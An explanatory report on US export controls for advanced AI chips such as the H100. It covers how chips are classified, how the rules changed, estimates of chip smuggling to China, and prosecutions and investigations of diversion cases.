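# Preventing diversion of advanced AI chips sold abroad: cloud delivery, usage monitoring and export compliance

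## What chip diversion is and how export law tries to stop it

Chip diversion means passing a controlled computer chip, or the computing power it provides, to a user or place that the law bars. The term comes from export control, the law by which a government decides which goods may leave the country and who may end up with them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods that also have military uses. Since October 2022 these rules have covered the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them from China's armed forces and security services. American companies may still sell the same chips in much of the rest of the world. A chip that reaches a lawful buyer there can later be diverted, and sometimes the buyer is not who the exporter thought.

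### What counts as an advanced AI chip

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. BIS decides which of these chips to control mainly by a measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so counting operations alone would overrate a chip whose maker quotes its speed on short numbers. Multiplying by the bit length corrects for that.

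Nvidia's H100 shows how the sum works. For the faster of its two main versions, Nvidia (2024) advertises about 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a footnote that the rate halves without "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. TPP counts the rate without the shortcut. In another datasheet Nvidia gives the more exact figure of 1,979 trillion, and half of that is about 989. So:

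989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip's 8-bit rate is twice as high, and the shorter bit length brings the product back to the same number.

According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the strictest class of controlled chips begins at a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into that class if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining a larger number of small, dense chips.

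### Why buyers need thousands, and how the chips reach them

One H100 is of little use to a company that wants to train a leading AI model. Training means running huge quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS reasoned that this work takes large clusters of chips and that leading developers increase the scale of their training severalfold each year.

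Under the same rule, BIS planned to control the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A single H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would need about 3,200 years to do that many. A cluster of 4,096 would need a little over nine months, and in practice a good deal longer, because no cluster keeps every chip at full speed. Large models also need many chips for memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 25 of them just to store a model with a trillion 16-bit weights. BIS still worries about small numbers of chips because it holds that military and intelligence services could use even a few.

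Many companies handle a chip before it reaches such a cluster. A designer such as Nvidia draws up the circuit, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures it. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the H100, according to PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*. A packaging firm joins the bare chip to its memory and tests it. Server makers then mount the finished chips, commonly eight to a machine, and sell the machines directly or through distributors. The buyer is often a data center operator, who provides the building, electricity, cooling and network. An operator who rents out the machines is a cloud provider, and its customers, the last in the chain, pay for computing time and may never see the hardware.

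Few of these companies can see much beyond their own customers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that exporters generally do not learn whether a buyer has passed the chips on. Diversion can also begin at manufacture, when a front company has a foundry make a powerful chip and misstates what the chip can do. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has set out procedures for foundries and packaging firms to guard against this. When finished chips are sold abroad, the doubt is about who will use them, since everyone agrees by then on what they are.

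A chip made in a Taiwanese foundry may be built into a server and shipped to its buyer without entering the United States. US export law can still apply to it through the "foreign direct product" rules. According to Cleary Gottlieb, these rules extend the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of US technology or software, or that come from a plant that is itself such a product.

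### An invented order from Johor

Suppose an operator in Johor, the Malaysian state that faces Singapore, orders 4,096 H100 chips in 512 servers and plans to rent most of them out. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone can draw 2.9 megawatts. Their aggregate TPP, which BIS has license applicants calculate by adding up the TPP of every chip, is about 65 million. The plan is not unlawful in itself, but BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, generally requires a license for Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion.

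The order could go wrong in three quite different ways.

Some of the servers might be shipped from Johor to China. This is diversion in the everyday sense, and someone who counts the machines in the hall and checks their serial numbers can find that they are missing.

A Chinese company might also gain control of the chips without moving them, by owning the company that operates the servers. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in a range of countries where the purchase then needed no license. Counting the machines would not reveal this, because the chips are at the address on the invoice and only the ownership records show the problem.

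The remaining possibility is that a wholly Malaysian operator still has every chip but rents them to a Chinese developer over the network. CSIS describes this as one of the routes open to companies such as Huawei, the Chinese technology group. Only data crosses a border, so the evidence is in rental contracts, payments and usage records, most of which the cloud provider holds. BIS did not add a license requirement aimed at this kind of remote access until the November 2026 rule.

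Buyers can also combine these routes. A subsidiary that buys chips under its own name can ship them elsewhere, and a company that could not buy them can rent them through an intermediary. A safeguard that works well against one route may therefore do nothing about another, and an exporter who proves that all 4,096 chips are in Johor has met only some of the legal requirements.

### The terms of the law

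For a physical product, an export is a shipment out of the United States. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) calls it a reexport if the controlled item then moves from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer if it passes from one person to another within the same foreign country. If the Johor operator sold fifty servers to a company in Singapore, that would be a reexport, while a sale to a neighboring firm would be an in-country transfer. Either can require American permission, even if both parties are Malaysian, because an American item stays under the EAR however many times its owners resell it.

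That permission is usually a license, which is BIS's authorization for a particular export, reexport or other regulated activity. The regulations also contain license exceptions, which anyone who meets the stated conditions may use without applying. The outcome of an application depends heavily on BIS's review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review.

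For these purposes, a buyer can count as Chinese because of where it is located or because of where it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, it includes China, and China here includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license for these chips wherever it operates. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore in much the same position as its parent.

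Several of the controls, including the one on remote access, apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. The EAR uses the word more broadly than ordinary speech does. BIS defines it to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, and infers that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them. If a sales manager hears that the Johor operator's largest customer will pay from a bank in Shenzhen and decides to ask nothing further, BIS could well argue that the manager had knowledge, even though the manager cannot be sure who the customer is. A vague suspicion does not meet the standard, and an exporter who asked sensible questions and was told skillful lies has a far better defense than one who never asked.

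### How the controls developed

BIS issued the first controls on October 7, 2022. They required exporters to get a license to send the most powerful chips, or computers containing them, to China or to certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties under special restrictions. The agency feared that China would use the chips for military modernization, weapons design and surveillance. It allowed no transition period because, it said, a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. But a Chinese company could still buy the chips through a subsidiary in a country the controls did not cover. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since November 17, 2023, closed that gap in law with the headquarters test. It also simplified the performance thresholds and extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries.

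The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further. It would have required a license to export the most strictly controlled chips anywhere in the world, with an exception for companies from eighteen close partners of the United States and a quota for most other countries. CSIS put the quota at around 50,000 H100s or equivalent chips per country, with a separate exception for orders of up to about 1,700. The Johor order would have been too large for that exception and would have used up about 8% of Malaysia's quota. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule, saying that it burdened companies and demoted dozens of countries to second-tier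 status. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and some exporters wondered whether the headquarters test, which the Diffusion Rule had moved to a different paragraph, had lapsed too. BIS confirmed in guidance in May 2026 that it had not. Meanwhile, BIS slightly softened its policy toward China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The November 2026 rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given to the foreign direct product rule for these chips.

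### The wish to sell

The U.S. government also wants American chips in many foreign data centers. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries around the world" while keeping it from adversaries. When it announced the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) again said it was committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commerce. The Biden administration had differed from this policy more about the means than the aim. Its officials argued in the AI Diffusion Rule that other countries could not get the full benefits of AI without large numbers of chips, and that American developers might need big clusters abroad to stay ahead.

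Part of the case for selling chips abroad rests on security. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, treats American leadership in technology as a requirement of national security, and losing customers can erode that leadership. During the comment period on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. CSIS adds that the United States can impose its rules on foreign factories and buyers only because they depend on its technology, so losing its lead would weaken the controls too. CSIS expects some restricted technology to get past the controls in any case, and values them for the time they gain.

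This argument holds only for chips that stay with lawful users. If Nvidia turned the Johor operator away, it would lose the sale of 4,096 chips, and the operator might buy from Huawei instead. If Nvidia made the sale and a Chinese developer got the machines, or most of their computing time, the United States would have the revenue but would also have supplied the user it meant to exclude.

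## How restricted chips have reached barred users

It is uncertain how often chips are diverted, because customs officers and prosecutors see only some of the sales. Researchers estimate how many chips are diverted from court papers, press investigations, Chinese procurement notices and trade statistics, and their ranges are wide.

### Estimates of the smuggled volume

In late 2023 the flow of diverted chips was probably still small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, expected it to grow because the world's stock of controlled chips was rising fast, creating more chances to divert them. By June 2025 CNAS thought smuggling was large enough to undermine the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median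 of about 140,000. CNAS also estimates that smuggled chips provided 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

CNAS estimated how many chips were smuggled into China using a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how much the totals vary. It modeled two kinds of smuggler. Some use shell companies to buy small lots from resellers in third countries. Others set up a real cloud company, order large lots directly from chip or server makers, and ship part of them on to China. The estimate's weak point is its inputs, such as the number of these fronts and the size of their orders, which CNAS took from press reports where it could. The total is too high if reporters found the unusually big smugglers, and too low if they found only the careless ones. CNAS also searched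 three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, whose stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s. It called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Some servers may be counted twice, since two brokers can easily advertise the same ones.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, extends the count to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit compares each chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of an H100, so one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as more than two. The median corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips and roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

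Epoch estimated the figure in two ways, one based on diversion and one on resale. The diversion estimate started with cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or reporters had described chips leaving the lawful supply chain, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese brokers, several dozen to a couple of hundred, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it estimated at about 200 to 12,000 for most of the period. After adding an allowance for chips that bypass brokers, it reached a median of about 700,000.

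The estimate of how many chips were diverted depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch estimates this rate at about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper bound as 60%), based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch acknowledges that the evidence does not allow a confident choice between these rates.

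Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for roughly 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of cases. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Super Micro entry comes from a federal indictment, while the Megaspeed entry is based on press reporting. Epoch allows for this by letting Megaspeed's contribution range from zero to 50,000 chips.

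The published estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Epoch borrowed much of its broker model from CNAS. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, based its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on the CNAS figure for 2024. An error in CNAS's inputs could therefore affect all three estimates.

Trade statistics provide evidence that does not depend on brokers or indictments. In a September 2026 note listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to 64,000 to 128,000 H100s at the price of $25,000 to $50,000 each in Epoch's cases. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it. Importing countries usually record where goods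 were made, while exporting countries record where they are headed, so lawful sales of Malaysian-built servers through Hong Kong could widen the gap. Many servers also contain no controlled chips.

Chinese procurement records show who some of the final buyers are. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government records and found A100s and H100s among the Nvidia products in them, years after the controls began. The records involve 374 companies, from state enterprises to shell companies. In its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the Washington nonprofit C4ADS counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts involving universities and research institutions from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, often inside large mixed orders. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong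 and China. These numbers are far smaller than Epoch's, partly because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. They are good evidence that barred users get chips, but a poor basis for estimating the total.

### Prosecutions in the United States

Court records are more reliable than any of these estimates for particular shipments, but they cover only the smugglers whom investigators identified and could charge. Investigators are few. BIS has a yearly enforcement budget of $55 million, while CNAS estimated that three reported smuggling deals had earned about $140 million in profit. Charges also come late. In October 2026 prosecutors announced a case about servers that a California dealer allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024, so the case was still part of the undetected share when Epoch drew up its list in April 2026. Epoch attributes fewer than 3,800 chips in total to the Houston and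 Tampa cases and an earlier one in Los Angeles, which is less than the single order from Johor.

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, with the help of more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The local US attorney told reporters that Hao Global was a shell company with virtually no assets and that Hsu's conviction was the first in an AI diversion case (KEDT, 2025). CyberScoop reports the $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses, but the Justice Department's figure includes attempts. Epoch, citing the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips as having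 reached China.

The export paperwork failed as a safeguard in the Houston case because Hsu and others misstated both the goods and their recipients. A false declaration works until someone inspects the goods or investigates the buyer. Prosecutors also charged two other men, the owner of a New York technology company and the chief executive of a Beijing company's US subsidiary. The allegations against them were still unproven as of December 2025. Prosecutors say the network used straw buyers, who told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no license, and then disguised the goods before shipping them. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* against the chief executive dates the alleged offense from November 2023.

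In a smaller case in Tampa, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of four people in November 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida front company that had never handled a property deal. Prosecutors allege that the group sent 400 A100s, the model before the H100, to China in two shipments, and that the wider scheme ran through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

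One of the four defendants ran the Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied AI chips to a real estate company. An independent supplier that asked about its customer's business might well have questioned the order, but if the allegation is true, asking this supplier to check its customer would have achieved nothing.

In one of two separate Los Angeles cases, the US Department of Justice announced a criminal complaint in August 2025 against two people who allegedly exported chips without a license from October 2022 to July 2025 through a company called ALX Solutions. Epoch puts the volume at about 1,600 chips. A complaint is an early stage of a prosecution, and the court took no pleas at the first hearing.

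The other case is much larger. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (US Department of Justice, 2026) announces a three-count indictment of the owner of a California technology company. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, names the company as EarthMade Computer and reports that, according to prosecutors, the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about their users and destinations. In one alleged order, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers, or some 8,500 chips at eight to a server. Two Malaysia-based shipping companies allegedly paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. Shippers do not usually pay for the cargo, so a seller or bank that compared the payer with the declared user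 would have had reason to question the payments.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that shipments in one of the Los Angeles cases were labeled for Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination required a license at the time, so the documents looked valid and a clerk could not have caught the problem from the paperwork alone. The November 2026 rule now generally requires a license for both countries. For the next stage of the journey, CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes preapproved shipping companies and digital waybills, which would make false papers harder to use and shipments easier to trace.

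Adding up the dollar figures from such cases is misleading. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, gets $974 million from four of them but notes that the figures measure different things. The Houston figure includes attempted exports, while the Tampa figure is money received from China. The outcomes also vary. By December 2026, the five US prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed, which involved 14 defendants, had led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

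### The Keelung servers

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted eight people over the sale of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Some reports list nine defendants because prosecutors charged another person in a related case about money siphoned from a distributor, according to Liberty Times.

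The alleged intermediary was a Taiwanese server dealer, Flying Tiger Technology, that had already passed the sellers' checks. Buyers of these servers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist and could not resell them. Nvidia and Super Micro staff had to inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers, and Flying Tiger ordered 130. Prosecutors allege the defendants knew that the data center listed for the order, run by Chief Telecom, had too little electricity and bandwidth for that many servers. The Nvidia manager allegedly asked his company to approve the order anyway and claimed the verification was complete.

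Prosecutors say that 74 of the 130 servers entered China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. At eight chips per server, the 74 would hold 592 chips, so the case is small by volume. It matters more for what it suggests about inspections. If the prosecutors are right, the check failed because a person Nvidia trusted to report on it lied. An honest visit would probably have exposed the order, because a missing power supply is hard to hide.

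The eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four of them. No verdict has been reported yet. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud provider in Singapore, and the evidence about it comes from journalists, company records and a senator's letter. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The gap of about 50,000 chips is roughly twelve times the size of the Johor order.

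Some of the missing chips might have been in transit or in storage. An October 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton cites a report that US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. The chips could have been left unopened because they were going to be shipped onward or because the building was behind schedule. Other details in the letter are harder to explain innocently. Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, most of its executives lived in China, and some of its chips came through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions.

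In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* revealed an active Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed. Investigators want to know whether the company moved chips into China without a license and whether it is in practice a Chinese company, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. The case therefore raises doubts about both the ownership check before the sale and the count of machines after it. The count did reveal a gap, but only after billions of dollars' worth of hardware had been delivered.

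### Purchases by subsidiaries and rented computing power

A Chinese company may be able to buy restricted chips through a foreign subsidiary instead of smuggling them. Between May 2025 and May 2026, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied, and some sellers apparently treated such subsidiaries as ordinary local buyers. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved this way in that year (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia*). If that is right, one year of such purchases could rival all the physical smuggling in Epoch's estimate. These purchases would be in addition to that estimate, because Epoch counted only chips that entered China.

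However, the figure is uncertain because it comes from one unnamed person. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) cites the South China Morning Post for the same number, also from a single source, who could be the same person. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance did not affect it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the license requirement by letter. So either many of the chips came from sellers who had no such letter, or Nvidia's controls failed, or the number is too high. The chips are probably still running, since BIS did not order data centers to stop using or servicing them.

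Renting servers leaves even less trace. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said at the time that it was verifying the reports. Tom's Hardware adds that the Chinese company had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, and that the Malaysian data center asked it to register a local company after Singapore began scrutinizing AI exports more closely. A cloud provider that checked only the name on the lease would have seen a Malaysian customer.

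Most such rentals were probably lawful at the time. Epoch noted in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed them, subject to end-use limits and sanctions lists. Evidence of renting before the November 2026 rule is therefore not in itself evidence of diversion, but it does show how much computing power the new rule has to cover. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the world's commercially rentable American chips at about 9 million H100-equivalents, out of some 20 million sold from 2022 through 2025. Chinese customers would need to rent about 7% of those rentable chips to match Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, though nobody has measured their actual share.

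### Routes and safeguards

| Route | Evidence and legal status | Safeguard meant to stop it | Where it failed or may have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US front company buys chips and exports them under false papers | Houston: guilty pleas by Hsu and Hao Global, charges against two others. Tampa: indictment. Los Angeles: one complaint, one indictment | License requirement, the supplier's check of its buyer, export declarations | False statements about goods and users; in Tampa, an allegedly complicit supplier |
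| An approved foreign dealer resells servers | Keelung: indictment | Buyer whitelist, ban on resale, site inspection | Insiders allegedly vouched for a site that could not run the servers |
| A foreign cloud provider imports chips and sends some onward | Megaspeed: press reports and a US investigation | Ownership checks before the sale, inventories after delivery | Unclear owners; about 50,000 chips not found at its sites |
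| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips in its own name | One unnamed source, through Reuters | Headquarters test in the license rules | Sellers' doubts about whether the test still applied |
| A Chinese company rents chips abroad | Press reports, mostly of rentals that were probably lawful before November 19, 2026 | Know-your-customer checks; since then, the license requirement for remote access | Leases in the names of local companies |
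| A barred user buys chips already inside China | Procurement records | None at the point of sale, since Chinese law does not forbid it | Every earlier safeguard had already failed |

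## Deciding whether a shipment needs a license

Before shipping an advanced AI chip, an exporter checks what class of chip it is, where it is going, where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, what the buyer will use it for, and whether anyone involved is on a government list. If any one of the answers is unfavorable, the exporter needs a license. The early checks are the easiest. An exporter can determine the chip's class from a datasheet in minutes, but it can take weeks to find out what the buyer intends to do with it.

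### The chip's class

BIS gives each item on its control list an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, which has a stricter class, 3A090.a, and a milder one, 3A090.b. The class depends on the chip's TPP and its performance density. The cut-offs date from the rule that BIS issued in October 2023:

| TPP | 3A090.a if density is | 3A090.b if density is | Outside both if density is |
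|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any value | – | – |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to under 5.92 | under 1.6 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | under 3.2 |
| Under 1,600 | – | – | any value |

The classification of a chip with a TPP of 2,000 depends on its area. At 300 square millimeters, its density is about 6.7 and it belongs in 3A090.a. At 500 square millimeters, the density is 4, which puts the chip in 3A090.b. At 800 square millimeters, the density is 2.5 and the chip is outside both classes, although its TPP is the same. The H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, is in 3A090.a whatever its size.

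Some consumer chips are exempt from 3A090. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment, Advanced Computing*, the law firm Wiley's summary of the 2023 rule, a chip is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. An ordinary gaming card can qualify. Without the TPP limit, the exemption would be easy to abuse, since the maker decides how to market a chip.

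The exporter also has to classify the machine that contains the chip. Computers that contain 3A090 chips have their own number, 4A090, but a server with encryption functions may belong under an encryption number such as 5A992. A catch-all clause used to cover any listed item that met the performance limits. Wiley explains that BIS replaced it in 2023 with specific ".z" paragraphs in nine ECCNs. An exporter can now look up whether the chip controls cover a server without interpreting a general clause.

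For an H100, a seller can start from Nvidia's own classification. A custom chip from a little-known designer is harder to classify because the designer may have misstated the chip's capabilities. Foundries and packaging firms must therefore presume that certain advanced chips are 3A090.a data center chips, unless BIS's rules treat the designer as "approved" or "authorized" or the firm overcomes the presumption in one of the permitted ways. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule allows fewer of those ways, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

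### The destination

For some countries, an exporter needs a license whoever the buyer is. The November 2026 rule dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and, as Morrison Foerster notes, restored the earlier one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS defines by concerns about national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. (Readers who look up the text will find "SI", for "super intelligence", where they expect "AI". An executive order changed the term.)

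BIS picked the five countries for their risk of diversion. The court cases support four of the choices, because the alleged smuggling routes ran through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Brazil, the fifth, appears in none of these cases. Some of the Keelung servers allegedly stopped in Japan on the way, but Japan is not on the list.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This lets the government respond when smugglers change routes, but only after someone notices the change. Commerce also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

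The five-country requirement does not apply if the buyer, or the company that will use the chips, has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In return, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file reports. For example, a server maker that sells to an American company's Malaysian subsidiary must report the sale, and an American cloud provider that ships its own servers to its data hall in Johor must report the shipment. BIS's summary of the rule mentions only "certain reporting requirements", so companies need to check the regulation for what to report and when.

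The exclusion spares American companies the wait for a license and still gives BIS a record of the sale. But it is a weaker safeguard than a license, since BIS does not have to approve the sale. An American headquarters is also poor evidence of honesty by itself, as Hao Global, the shell company in the Houston case, was American.

### The headquarters of the buyer and its parent

A sale to any other country can still need a license under the headquarters test, which BIS reaffirmed in its guidance of May 31, 2026. For example, a sale to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Japan needs a license unless one of a few exceptions applies.

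Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes exporters' doubts about the headquarters test to the way BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had made the test for 3A090.a chips part of its new worldwide license requirement, so exporters who looked up the law found a requirement BIS had dropped and one it had kept in the same paragraph. BIS reasons in the guidance that its promise not to enforce the rule covered only what the rule had added, and the headquarters test already existed.

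The EAR forbid unlicensed sales, and they also forbid people to use, store or service an item they know was sold in violation of the rules. Read strictly, the guidance could have forced data centers that already had such chips to switch off machines they had bought in good faith, and repair companies to refuse to fix them. BIS therefore said that, "until further notice", "bona fide" data center operators do not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of the guidance.

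The relief covers only operators who otherwise comply with the EAR, and it does not allow them to buy more chips. It also does not excuse the companies that sold the chips without a license, and the guidance refers to the procedure for reporting one's own violations. An operator that plans to run the chips for five years cannot count on the relief, because BIS has set no end date and can withdraw it at any time.

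To apply the headquarters test, the exporter has to identify the ultimate parent, which can be difficult if the owners use holding companies or nominees.

### End uses and listed parties

Some license requirements depend on what the buyer will do with the chips. The EAR restrict exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and for military and military-intelligence uses in certain countries. The November 2026 rule adds a control on data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. This control applies worldwide if the exporter has knowledge of that use.

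The exporter then checks the names of everyone in the transaction against the government's lists, above all the Entity List. The check needs to cover the end user and any intermediary that receives the goods on the way, as well as the buyer, because any of them may be a listed company.

A subsidiary with a different name can pass this check. In September 2025, BIS tried to address this with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the Entity List's license requirements to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The rule was in force for about six weeks. Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* reports that the Trump administration agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension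 from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027.

The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips if the listed company is Chinese, because its foreign subsidiaries need a license anyway under the headquarters test. It matters more if the listed company is based in, say, Singapore. Its subsidiary in a country with no destination-based license requirement could buy chips without a license, unless BIS has listed the subsidiary too or the intended use requires one. A careful exporter would still treat the subsidiary's link to a listed company as a warning sign.

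### H200-class chips for China

BIS used to presume that it would deny license applications for buyers in China. Under a rule in effect since January 15, 2026, it reviews applications for some chips case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory chips, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

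BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below both the TPP and memory bandwidth limits. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, but it has more memory and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The H100 is also below both limits. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, which puts it over the TPP limit.

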